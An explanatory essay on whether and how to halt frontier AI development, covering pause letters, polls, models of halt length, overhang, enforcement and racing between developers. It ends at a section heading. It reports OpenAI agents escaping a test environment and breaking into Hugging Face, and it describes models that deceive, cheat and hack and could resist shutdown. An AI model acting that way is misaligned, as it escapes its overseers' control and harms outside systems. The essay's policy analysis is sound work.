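# Arguing for a halt to frontier AI development while working on it

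## What does a call to halt frontier AI development ask for?

A call to halt frontier AI development is a demand that the makers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems stop making more capable ones, either temporarily or indefinitely. Scientists, campaigners and politicians have issued several such calls since 2023. Some people who agree with them work at the companies that would have to stop. "Halt" covers any such stop, including a pause, a moratorium or a ban. These can be quite different policies, and people who sign the same public statement often have different ones in mind.

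### The technology and the worry

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and also the work of making more capable ones. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that prompted the first big call for a pause in 2023, is now far behind the frontier. Developers train a frontier model by running a program that processes enormous quantities of text, images and other data and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. This takes so much computing power that only a few companies can do it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

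Researchers who fear a catastrophe worry first about loss of control, in which an AI system pursues something its makers did not intend and they cannot correct it or shut it down. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Misuse is a separate worry. In 2022, researchers showed that a model for designing medicines could also design new biochemical weapons. Both dangers grow if AI takes over AI research, because the models might then improve faster than anyone can check them. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma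 as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something about as bad. The figure rose to 10% when the question named loss of control. Since a catastrophe caused by loss of control can't be more likely than one caused by AI advances of any kind, it is safer to treat these numbers as a sign of worry than as measurements of risk.

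A safety-focused researcher is someone whose main professional aim is to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI, whether or not an AI company employs them. Many of them work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Others test models for dangerous abilities or study what goes on inside them. People usually contrast safety work with capabilities work, which makes models able to do more. The two overlap, since a model that follows its users' intentions more closely is also a better product. Critics therefore sometimes accuse companies of safetywashing, which means using safety work or language to make risky development look acceptable.

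### What a halt has to specify

Any demand for a halt has to settle what stops, who stops, when the stop begins and what ends it.

The best-known proposals are narrower than a halt to all AI training, which would also stop work on spam filters and medical image readers. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, suggested limiting the total computation used in a training run, which most researchers at the time considered a good proxy for a model's power. Such a limit is easy to state but becomes outdated as better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Other proposals would stop only superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, or only the use of AI to build better AI.

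A halt can be unilateral, made by one company or country alone, or joint, made by all the main ones together. In June 2026, Anthropic asked for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing, which would make a halt joint. OpenAI's partial stop in July was unilateral. The standard objection to any unilateral halt is that rivals will carry on, as the US Treasury has argued: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

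A halt can begin at once or wait for a trigger, such as a dangerous test result or the agreement of rivals. People often confuse the two. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary on a letter from AI company employees, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) insists on the difference between wanting the option to slow down and wanting to slow down now.

A halt may end on a set date, end once certain conditions are met, or have no planned end. If the conditions are so demanding that nobody ever meets them, a pause is in effect a ban. A ban can also turn out to be temporary, since a legislature can repeal it. How a halt ends also matters because of overhang, the computing power or know-how that builds up during the halt and allows a sudden jump in capabilities when development resumes.

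| Policy | What stops | Who stops | When it starts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or moratorium | Often training above some size | One developer, one country or all | Usually at once | A date, or stated conditions |
| Ban | Often superintelligence alone | Usually everyone | Usually at once | Nothing set in advance |
| Conditional halt | Whatever the proposal names | Often all the main developers | When the trigger occurs | A date, conditions or nothing |
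| Pacing | Nothing; development goes on more slowly | Usually all the main developers | At once or on a trigger | Safety work catching up |

Pacing limits the speed of progress so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made proposals of this kind. Pacing is not a halt, but the table includes it because people who want pacing and people who want a halt regularly sign the same texts.

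### The pause letter of March 2023

The first call to reach a wide public was Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, eight days after the release of GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". It asked for the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would enforce. The letter also asked for lasting measures, including a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm.

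The institute called for a joint halt to training above a certain level, starting immediately and lasting at least six months. It said it did not want to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on sale.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when the press began covering it. Fortune (2023) named Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, among them. The letter now has 31,810 signatures. Institute staff wrote the text with advice from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signatories saw it only when they were asked to sign. Some signatories hedged afterwards. After the letter leaked early, pranksters also added the names of people who had not signed.

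Within the week, by the institute's account, a policy group asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO called on governments to adopt an ethical framework for AI. The pause "never happened", according to The Deep View's *Despite global pressure, Americans want the tech industry to slow down*, about a year later. Whether the letter failed depends on how one reads its purpose, which was partly to get the subject talked about. The institute had conceded from the start that the rules it wanted would take longer than six months to build, and it hoped the letter would "help channel the political will" for them.

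### The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute's second call, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, is a single sentence below a paragraph of context. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

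AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch on 22 October 2025. They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, the businessman Richard Branson and Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump. The institute soon counted almost 65,000, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and its website has since listed 134,015. The stated purpose was to create common knowledge of how many experts oppose a rush to superintelligence, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A public list of names shows people who may have thought they were alone in their worry that thousands of others share it.

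It is less clear exactly what they all agreed to. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the launch release (Hardin, 2026; now dated March 2026 on the institute's website), quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that "experts want to ban it". In the same release Russell, who also signed, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, nevertheless used the word "moratorium" when it reported on the statement, and Mowshowitz, another signatory, headlined his own account *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. By the definitions above it is a moratorium, since it names the conditions for its own end. But people can sign it as a ban if they doubt that scientists will ever agree on safety,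 or as a licensing rule if they expect agreement in a few years.

"Superintelligence" is also loosely defined. The paragraph of context defines it as outperforming all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while the launch release uses "most" instead of "essentially all". A good deal of AI development could fall under the second definition but not the first.

Tegmark defends the loose wording in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, where he argues that experts and legislators can settle the wording of a law later, once the political will exists. An OpenAI employee who replied to him refused to sign because of the loose wording, arguing that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is or how working towards it differs from working on AI in general, and that a prohibition might drive the work into secrecy. Both have a point. Vague wording suits a text meant to show breadth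 of concern, but it is a poor basis for deciding which training run is illegal. A signature on the 2025 statement shows that the signatory opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, but not whether that person would stop the next model.

People have also read the word "pace" differently. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks for tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause", while one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote beside his name that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

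No chief executive of a leading US developer signed the 2025 statement, though Tegmark says he offered it to all of them. Several had signed a 2023 statement that warned of extinction from AI but proposed no particular policy. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and to halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, according to Common Dreams. Their definition of superintelligence also requires the ability to resist human attempts to shut it down.

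### How much of the public wants a halt?

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% of adults held this view, while 19% were content with the pace and 2% wanted it faster. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported 64% in an AP-NORC poll that October. People who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily want it stopped, though, and support for stopping it depends heavily on the question asked.

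About two-thirds of people support a pause when asked about it by itself. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a survey of 1,509 US adults conducted between 30 July and 4 August 2025. Interviewers told respondents that "some experts have proposed a temporary pause" on AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, to last until stronger regulations are in place, and asked whether they supported or opposed it. In all, 67% were in favour (36% strongly), 16% were against and 17% were not sure. The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal, and more than two-thirds supported it. Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, though a campaign's own poll deserves somewhat less weight.

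Support for stopping AI development drops by half when a poll also offers a milder choice. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave US adults four options for what American AI companies should do and asked which came closest to their view. It found that 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, found the same preference for slowing over stopping. In June, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) let voters choose among policies, and mandatory safety standards drew more support than any alternative.

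The Verasight and Quinnipiac questions were asked at different times and set different conditions for resuming development, so wording alone may not explain the gap between 67% and 30%. Still, many Americans would probably accept a pause but prefer something less strict. Campaigners can therefore cite majority support for a halt and opponents can reply that most people would not choose one, and both would be accurate.

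### Policy, advocacy and employment

Arguments about a halt often mix three questions: whether a halt is good policy, whether a given person should argue for it, and whether that person may keep working on frontier AI in the meantime.

Whether to halt frontier AI development is a question about consequences. It depends on whether a halt would make the world safer and whether it could hold while rivals had reason to break it. Arguing for a halt in public raises further issues, such as what a statement achieves and how much influence the speaker loses by making it. A person's first-best policy is the one they would choose if every option were open, and their second-best policy is the one they promote because it seems attainable. A researcher may privately prefer a worldwide ban but use her credibility to promote mandatory testing, and it is not obvious that she owes the public an account of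 her preference. Whether to stay in the job is a question of personal ethics. It depends partly on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if she declined it, and partly on complicity, which is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others commit.

People combine their answers in different ways. Tegmark describes someone at a leading AI company who would have signed the 2025 statement but feared for his career. The OpenAI employee who thought the statement was bad policy still encouraged any colleague who agreed with it to sign. Gao called for slowing the race while working for one of the companies in it.

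## Would a halt make the arrival of advanced AI safer?

Most public argument about a halt concerns rivals who would ignore it. The merits of a halt are easier to judge by first assuming that everyone would comply. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, makes this assumption in part of a March 2026 essay on "capability restraint", his term for deliberately slowing or stopping progress in what AI can do. In his idealised case, a halt binds every developer, begins and ends for good reasons, and does no harm apart from the delay itself. Even then, it is not obvious whether there should be a halt or how long it should last.

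The argument for a halt has four premises:

1. At the present pace, the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI is unacceptably high.
2. More time before the arrival of more powerful systems would lower that risk.
3. People would use the time well.
4. The delay would cost less than the reduction in risk is worth.

Someone can accept the first premise and still oppose a halt because she thinks the time would be wasted. Someone else may think the danger is modest but favour a short halt because she expects a few months of work to remove most of it.

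### How much risk is too much?

Estimates of the risk range from 5% or 10%, the typical researcher's answer in the 2022 survey, to near-certainty, the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating the risk as a fixed number, like the roll of "grim cosmic dice". He thinks it depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The first premise holds either way, since the speed of development is one of those choices.

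Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on the alternative. Opponents of rapid development often compare it to Russian roulette. The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to compare it to a heart patient considering dangerous surgery. A 10% chance of dying in the operation may be reasonable if the patient will otherwise die of the disease, though the same risk would be outrageous in a game. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that a safe superintelligence might cure.

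The surgery comparison leaves open when the patient should have the operation. If a better surgeon arrives next month, the patient should probably wait. So the case for a halt depends less on the size of the risk than on how fast the risk would fall during the halt. A 50% risk that no amount of research could reduce would be a reason to give up on superintelligence, or perhaps to gamble on it, but a temporary halt would only postpone the choice. A 5% risk that two years of work could cut to 1% would be a better reason for a temporary halt.

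Carlsmith has a simpler argument for at least being able to stop. Anyone who admits that humanity survives some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, yet opposes all slowing down, has in effect accepted that in those scenarios "our plan is to die". He calls the alternative "building the brakes". His argument supports preparing for a halt more strongly than halting now, because someone who sees only a small chance of needing the brakes can still want them to work.

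### What would researchers do with the time?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei says this was always the hard question for people who wanted a pause. He argues that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers could have learned so little from the models of the time, which could not act coherently in the world over long tasks and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He compares studying those models to prevent such dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, so researchers can examine the failures they want to prevent. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk.

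Two developments persuaded him that slowing down had become necessary as well as useful. Since about the summer of 2026, progress had sped up drastically because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months.

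His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team lasting access, much like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
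- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

None of these steps would halt training, and the evaluators alone would not slow it. The evaluators could check whether a promise to slow down was being kept, but the promise would have to come from the other two steps.

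His November essay is more specific about how to slow down. It proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days in which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that applying a waiting period to every improvement from January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). These are middle values from very wide ranges. If they are even roughly right, the waiting period alone would gain much less time than the year or two Amodei hopes for, although he would let a government agency lengthen it.

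The AI Futures Project also thinks a year or two would not be enough. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". He doubts researchers are close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work as the companies plan. His group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate an international slowdown.

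Part of this disagreement is about how low the risk should be. Cutting it from 20% to 5% would be the kind of large reduction Amodei hopes for, but the risk would still be far from very small. The rest is about how fast alignment research can progress, which nobody has a good way to measure. Researchers can count the faults they have fixed in existing models, but that count is little evidence about the faults of a system that does not exist yet.

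How much a halt would help depends largely on who would do the alignment research. Carlsmith expects AI systems to do a large share of it, because human alignment researchers are few and slow. If that works, a halt of a few years could produce far more research than humans alone could do in that time. But powerful models would have to keep running on a great deal of computing power during the halt, and someone would have to make sure that the models doing the safety research were themselves safe. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think that researchers of current human intelligence should be attempting the problem. They would use the time to make people more intelligent and leave alignment to them. Carlsmith thinks a biological route would take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop the methods and create the enhanced people, who would then need time to do the research. Copying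 human brains into software could be faster once it was possible, but fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

In 2023, opponents of a pause argued that it would deprive safety researchers of strong models, since a limit at the level of GPT-4 would have confined them to testing their ideas on GPT-4 and weaker systems. They pointed to the years before 2020, when there were no general-purpose models worth studying and researchers relied on theory and toy experiments, much of which later seemed irrelevant to the systems that companies built. This is a fair reading of the history, and Amodei's remark about bacteria makes the same point. But one of these opponents also found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially better aligned. The agents of 2026 have made that confidence look misplaced, although it took stronger models to reveal the problem, which supports the opponent's point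 about access.

The objection is weaker against a halt that begins now. Researchers would still have the current models, which Amodei himself calls an almost endless gold mine of insight, and they are unlikely to run out of things to study in a year. The objection can also be made in any year, because next year's models will always be more instructive than this year's. Anyone who uses it to oppose a halt today should therefore say when it would stop applying.

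Different people might be in charge of AI development when a halt ended. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a 2026 exchange, discusses Leicht's description of a pause as "resampling" the situation, or drawing a new one more or less at random. A supporter of pausing objects that a pause buys time to improve the situation. Leicht accepts the point as fair but doubts that the present companies and their financing would survive a pause intact. Whether new developers made AI safer would depend on how careful they were compared with today's leaders. A halt that cut off the companies' income could also cut off the money for their safety teams, unless governments or charities replaced it.

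### What does a year of delay cost?

A halt postpones whatever benefits the halted systems would have brought. Some benefits could arrive anyway, since most proposals leave existing models and narrow medical tools alone. Carlsmith thinks developers could get a lot from systems that are less general or less autonomous, but he suspects advocates of this approach underestimate what the world would give up.

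Bostrom's first calculation compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it then raises life expectancy if the chance that AI kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. If the medical advances added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%. These figures are of very little use in judging a temporary halt, because they leave out the option of waiting. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

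A small example shows how the sums work when waiting is possible. Suppose that building superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of ending humanity, and that each year of safety research during a halt removes a tenth of the risk that remains. The risk is then 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. Suppose also that each year brings a 0.1% chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, destroys civilisation first. The last figure is Carlsmith's, and corresponds to about 10% a century. Finally, suppose that a safe superintelligence would remove those other dangers. This is generous to the case against waiting. The chance that humanity comes through both the wait and the launch, after a halt of *n* years, is

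0.999ⁿ × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9ⁿ).

Without a halt, the chance is 80%. It rises to about 82% after a one-year halt and 92% after ten years, and peaks at 96% after 29 years. By then the risk from AI is a little under 1%, and another year of research would reduce it by less than the 0.1% lost by waiting that year.

If only people who are already alive count, the goal is to maximize the chance that any given one of them lives to see a safe superintelligence. The drawback of waiting is then that some of them die in the meantime, at a rate Carlsmith puts at 0.75% a year, based on about 60 million deaths among 8 billion people. Replacing 0.999 with 0.9925 in the formula shortens the best halt to about ten years. Bostrom assumes a death rate of 2.5%, and his table gives a best halt of about eight months for the same starting risk and rate of safety progress.

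| Who counts | Yearly cost of waiting | Best length of halt | AI risk remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity, including future generations | 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% |
| People now alive, with Carlsmith's death rate | 0.75% | 10 years | 7% |
| People now alive, with Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 8 months | 19% |

Bostrom maximises expected years of life instead of the chance of survival, but this changes his answer by only a few months. The death rate accounts for most of the difference. He gets an annual death rate of 2.5% by dividing one by the 40 years the average person has left, which treats death as equally likely every year. Most deaths come late in life, and his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out at just under 0.8% a year. Carlsmith thinks 2.5% is too high, and for a halt of a few years he seems to be right. Over several decades the actual rate would move closer to 2.5%,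 because the people now alive would grow old.

The answers also depend heavily on the other assumptions. If the starting risk is 5%, the best halt for humanity is about 16 years, and people now alive should not wait at all. If it is 1%, humanity should wait about seven months. Carlsmith criticises advocates who talk as though a halt would be worthwhile even at a risk of 1% or less, however slowly safety research was advancing, and the example supports his criticism. If existing AI made biological weapons easier to build and the yearly danger from other sources rose to 0.5%, the best halt for humanity would shrink from 29 years to 14. If research removed only 1% of the remaining risk each year, humanity should wait 79 years, but people now alive should again not wait.

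The figure of 29 years is probably too high, because researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, and research seldom advances at a steady rate for decades. Even in the example, roughly three-quarters of the total gain comes in the first ten years. Carlsmith himself concludes that a delay of at least a few years, and possibly quite a bit longer, would be worthwhile under a wide range of assumptions.

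When Bostrom discounts future years of life by 3% annually, the best delay in the case above grows from eight months to 2.6 years. If he also assumes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good, it is best not to delay at all. In his basic model, a starting risk of 50% makes the best delay 9.4 years. Across the many variations he tries, long delays are best only when the risk starts very high and research reduces it at a moderate speed, because fast research soon makes further delay unnecessary and very slow research achieves too little to justify waiting.

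People are more willing to gamble on AGI when they ignore future generations, but some risk can still be acceptable when future generations are counted. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) considered humanity as a whole and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. He found that selfish actors should be willing to accept a higher risk.

Critics have attacked Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mainly for what it leaves out. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, which he calls "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. One commenter in the online discussion of the paper predicted that people would quote its arithmetic as loose support for acceleration. The reply was that the paper considers only the interests of existing people, which is one component of a sensible view but not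 necessarily the whole. The paper also says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Carlsmith calls ignoring future people in this context "a morally glaring omission". He also doubts that Bostrom has described what people now alive want. If the model were right about their interests, they ought to be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, and hardly anyone is. The polls on the pace of AI also support this doubt. Preferences about timing may differ by age and health, though. Bostrom notes that an old or sick person has less to lose from an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old, and may not live to benefit from a late one.

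### Should a halt begin now or wait for a warning?

Many people who want a halt at some point don't want it yet. In the debate after the 2023 pause letter, supporters of a conditional halt proposed that developers stop when a model failed a standard test of dangerous abilities, and resume when they could show that the danger would not arise. One suggested test measured whether a model could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Developers would stop well before a model could do this reliably.

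Supporters of a conditional halt had two main reasons for waiting. Safety researchers would have stronger models to study when the halt came. Evidence of danger would also build up in the meantime, so governments and companies would be more willing to stop and would probably stop for longer. A conditional halt was also easier to agree on, because it required nobody to give up anything they were already doing, and few people object to the principle of not building a very dangerous system. Its supporters conceded that it was harder to explain to the public and easier for companies to game.

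Bostrom's work on timing makes the first reason more precise. He expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent but have not yet released it widely, because researchers can then test that system and use it in their research. In one of his scenarios, research reduces risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% for a year, 5% for five years, and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts about 1.3 years from the moment the system exists. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that if a pause comes too early and people conclude that it was pointless, they may refuse a later one that they need. The rates in the scenario are assumptions, and the windfall depends on being able to study a very dangerous system without losing control of it.

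The main reply is that nobody can tell in advance when models become dangerous. Bostrom's own model of safety testing assumes that tests can identify a clearly terrible system but usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Lifland writes that contested judgement calls are unavoidable given current risk assessment. His group therefore prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, a limit that applies whether or not anyone has shown a particular model to be unsafe. Laws and treaties also take years to prepare, and if AI is speeding up its own development, serious danger may follow the first clear warning sooner than that. Supporters of an immediate pause were already making this point in 2023.

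Events since then partly support both sides. The evidence built up and changed some minds, including Amodei's. But OpenAI's partial stop in July did not lead to a general halt, and the leading companies kept developing AI. The prediction that warnings would create the will to stop has so far come true only in part. It is also harder now than in 2023 to oppose an immediate halt because the warnings have yet to arrive. Someone who favoured waiting for a dangerous incident could now support a halt without changing their principles.

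Carlsmith prefers rules that apply again at every new level of capability, rather than a single pause. Developers would stop at each level until they had met the safety standard for the next one, and regulators could adjust the standard, for instance if unapproved projects were catching up. Nobody would have to guess the one right moment to stop, but each decision to let developers continue would still depend on the same imperfect tests.

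### Would a halt end in a sudden jump?

The overhang objection is that a halt would let danger build up for later. Suppose that governments forbid large training runs for two years while chips and training methods keep improving. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, reaching the same performance would take an eighth as much computing power by the end of the two years. Better chips would add to this gain. Opponents of the pause proposed in 2023 calculated that computing power per dollar would grow 16-fold in ten years if it kept doubling every two and a half years, as it had from 2006 to 2021. If the halt ended all at once, developers could use the accumulated gains in a single training run.

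A jump of this kind would be dangerous because people correct mistakes most easily when each new model is only a little stronger than the last. They can then use older, well-tested models to help check the new one. A jump would also give society less practice living with intermediate systems.

Several things could reduce the overhang. Developers find better methods partly by running large experiments, so a halt that limited experiments would also slow this progress. Governments could lift the limits in stages, although developers would still have better hardware and advance faster than if there had been no halt. Governments could also include chip production in the halt, but this would be much harder politically because many other industries use the same chips.

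The objection also assumes that progress without a halt would be fairly gradual. That was a reasonable expectation in 2023, when its supporters argued that gradual progress was the default and that a pause might disrupt it. If Amodei is right that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps to build its own successors, there may be a sudden jump with or without a halt. The choice would then be between a jump now and a jump after some years of safety research. Overhang is still a good reason to plan how a halt will end, but it is a weaker reason than it used to be to oppose one.

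### Who would control a halt, and who would end it?

For everyone to comply with a halt, someone would have to enforce it, and that could concentrate power. This is Carlsmith's most salient worry about capability restraint, though he doesn't think ordinary national regulation adds much to it. The US aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any, and many companies still make them. An AI regulator could likewise approve or forbid training runs without controlling a powerful model of its own. The worry is greater if governments merge AI development into one international project, or if a single country uses AI-powered military supremacy to stop everyone else. Some opponents of the 2023 pause went further and argued that any government strong enough to enforce a global halt would risk becoming a permanent tyranny.

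A longer halt requires more power to enforce. Carlsmith thinks that for a few years a large coalition of countries could probably rely on controlling chips and data centres, which are expensive, conspicuous and come from few suppliers. But as training methods improve, dangerous work needs less computing power, so enforcers would eventually have to watch researchers as well as data centres. Carlsmith finds chip controls much less frightening than the surveillance needed to be highly confident that no illicit project exists anywhere. This is a reason to doubt the 29 years in the example above, which assumed that enforcement had no downsides. It is a much weaker objection to a halt of two or three years.

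Without a halt, power could also become concentrated in whichever company or government reaches superintelligence first. A halt might give other institutions time to prepare for that. Carlsmith suggests that an international regime could divide oversight among independent bodies, publish what it does, and lapse unless its members renewed it. He leaves open whether restraint would make concentrated power more or less likely on balance.

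A temporary halt could also become permanent without anyone choosing that. Bostrom compares the decision to resume with getting into cold water. A person who has resolved to swim may keep putting it off because the discomfort is immediate and the benefit is not. Similarly, whoever controls the launch of superintelligence could decide each year that it is still too early. If the decision always rests with people who are neither very old nor very ill, each generation of them may have good selfish reasons to wait a few more decades, and meanwhile everyone alive at the start of the halt will die.

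Very strict conditions for resuming would have the same effect. Some advocates want a formal proof of safety or a near-unanimous consensus. Carlsmith thinks such absolute standards can mislead, because the other dangers continue while people wait for the standard to be met. He would have regulators keep weighing the benefits of waiting another year against the drawbacks.

Carlsmith believes that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake. He also doubts that a permanent halt is possible, since someone would eventually evade any real one. Bostrom also thinks competition among several developers would probably prevent endless delay, and he worries more about delay under a single dominant country or an international body with wide discretion. A halt that nobody can evade is also the most likely to outlast its purpose. A fixed time limit, like the six months in the 2023 letter,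 would guard against that, but development would resume when it expired even if the research had failed.

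## Could a halt hold if rivals can carry on?

Someone can want every developer to stop and still refuse to stop alone. If everyone stops, dangerous systems arrive later and researchers gain time. If only the most cautious company stops, its rivals may build the same systems almost as soon and with less care. Whether this reasoning is sound depends on what rivals would actually do. Critics often treat it as an excuse, and sometimes it is one.

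### A careful developer and a reckless one

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A careful developer and a reckless one must each stop or continue. The careful developer scores the four outcomes out of 100 by how good it expects each to be for the world. The left-hand column of scores is the starting point, and each of the other columns changes one number, shown in bold.

| Outcome | Stopping depends on the rival | Continuing is always better | Stopping is always better |
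|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Only the careful developer continues | 85 | **95** | 85 |
| Both continue | 70 | 70 | **58** |
| Only the reckless developer continues | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With the left-hand scores, a careful developer that knows its rival will stop should stop too, since 90 beats 85. If it knows the rival will continue, it should also continue, since 70 beats 60. Usually it doesn't know what the rival will do. If *p* is the chance that the rival stops, stopping scores 90*p* + 60(1 − *p*) on average, and continuing scores 85*p* + 70(1 − *p*). Stopping is then better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. A developer that puts the chance at one-half should continue, even though it prefers a joint stop to every other outcome and can sincerely campaign for one.

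The developer gains 5 points by stopping if the rival also stops and loses 10 if the rival continues. Stopping therefore makes sense only if the rival is at least twice as likely to stop as to continue, which means a probability of at least two-thirds. If being left behind scored 50 instead of 60, the loss would be 20, and the rival would have to be at least four times as likely to stop as to continue.

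This calculation assumes that the rival decides independently. Suppose instead that the rival has a 50% chance of stopping if the careful developer stops first, and a 20% chance otherwise. Stopping is then worth 75 on average and continuing 73. So a developer with real influence over its rival can have reason to stop first at odds that would be too low if the rival decided independently.

In the middle column, the careful developer thinks the best outcome is to have the frontier to itself. Continuing is now better whatever the rival does. If the rival scores the outcomes the same way from its own side, both continue and get 70, although both would prefer the 90 they would get from a joint stop. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer would continue even if it were certain that the other would stop, so trust doesn't solve the problem. An enforced agreement does, because a penalty worth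 more than 5 points for breaking it would make each side keep it as long as the other did.

In the right-hand column, a race between the careful and reckless developers is worse than letting the reckless one continue alone, so the careful developer should stop even if nobody follows.

Which column applies depends partly on how the careful developer affects a race that continues anyway. It may make the race safer, if rivals copy its precautions, but it may also speed the race up, because they hurry to keep up. Amodei relies on the first effect, which he calls a "race to the top", but he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If the acceleration does more harm than the example does good, the right-hand column applies.

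The choice between the left-hand and middle columns depends on how safe the careful developer would be if it alone continued. A company that trusts its own methods may well prefer continuing alone to a joint stop. Companies have obvious motives to overrate their own care, and if two companies each believe they are the careful one, both will continue.

### Can the companies make an agreement themselves?

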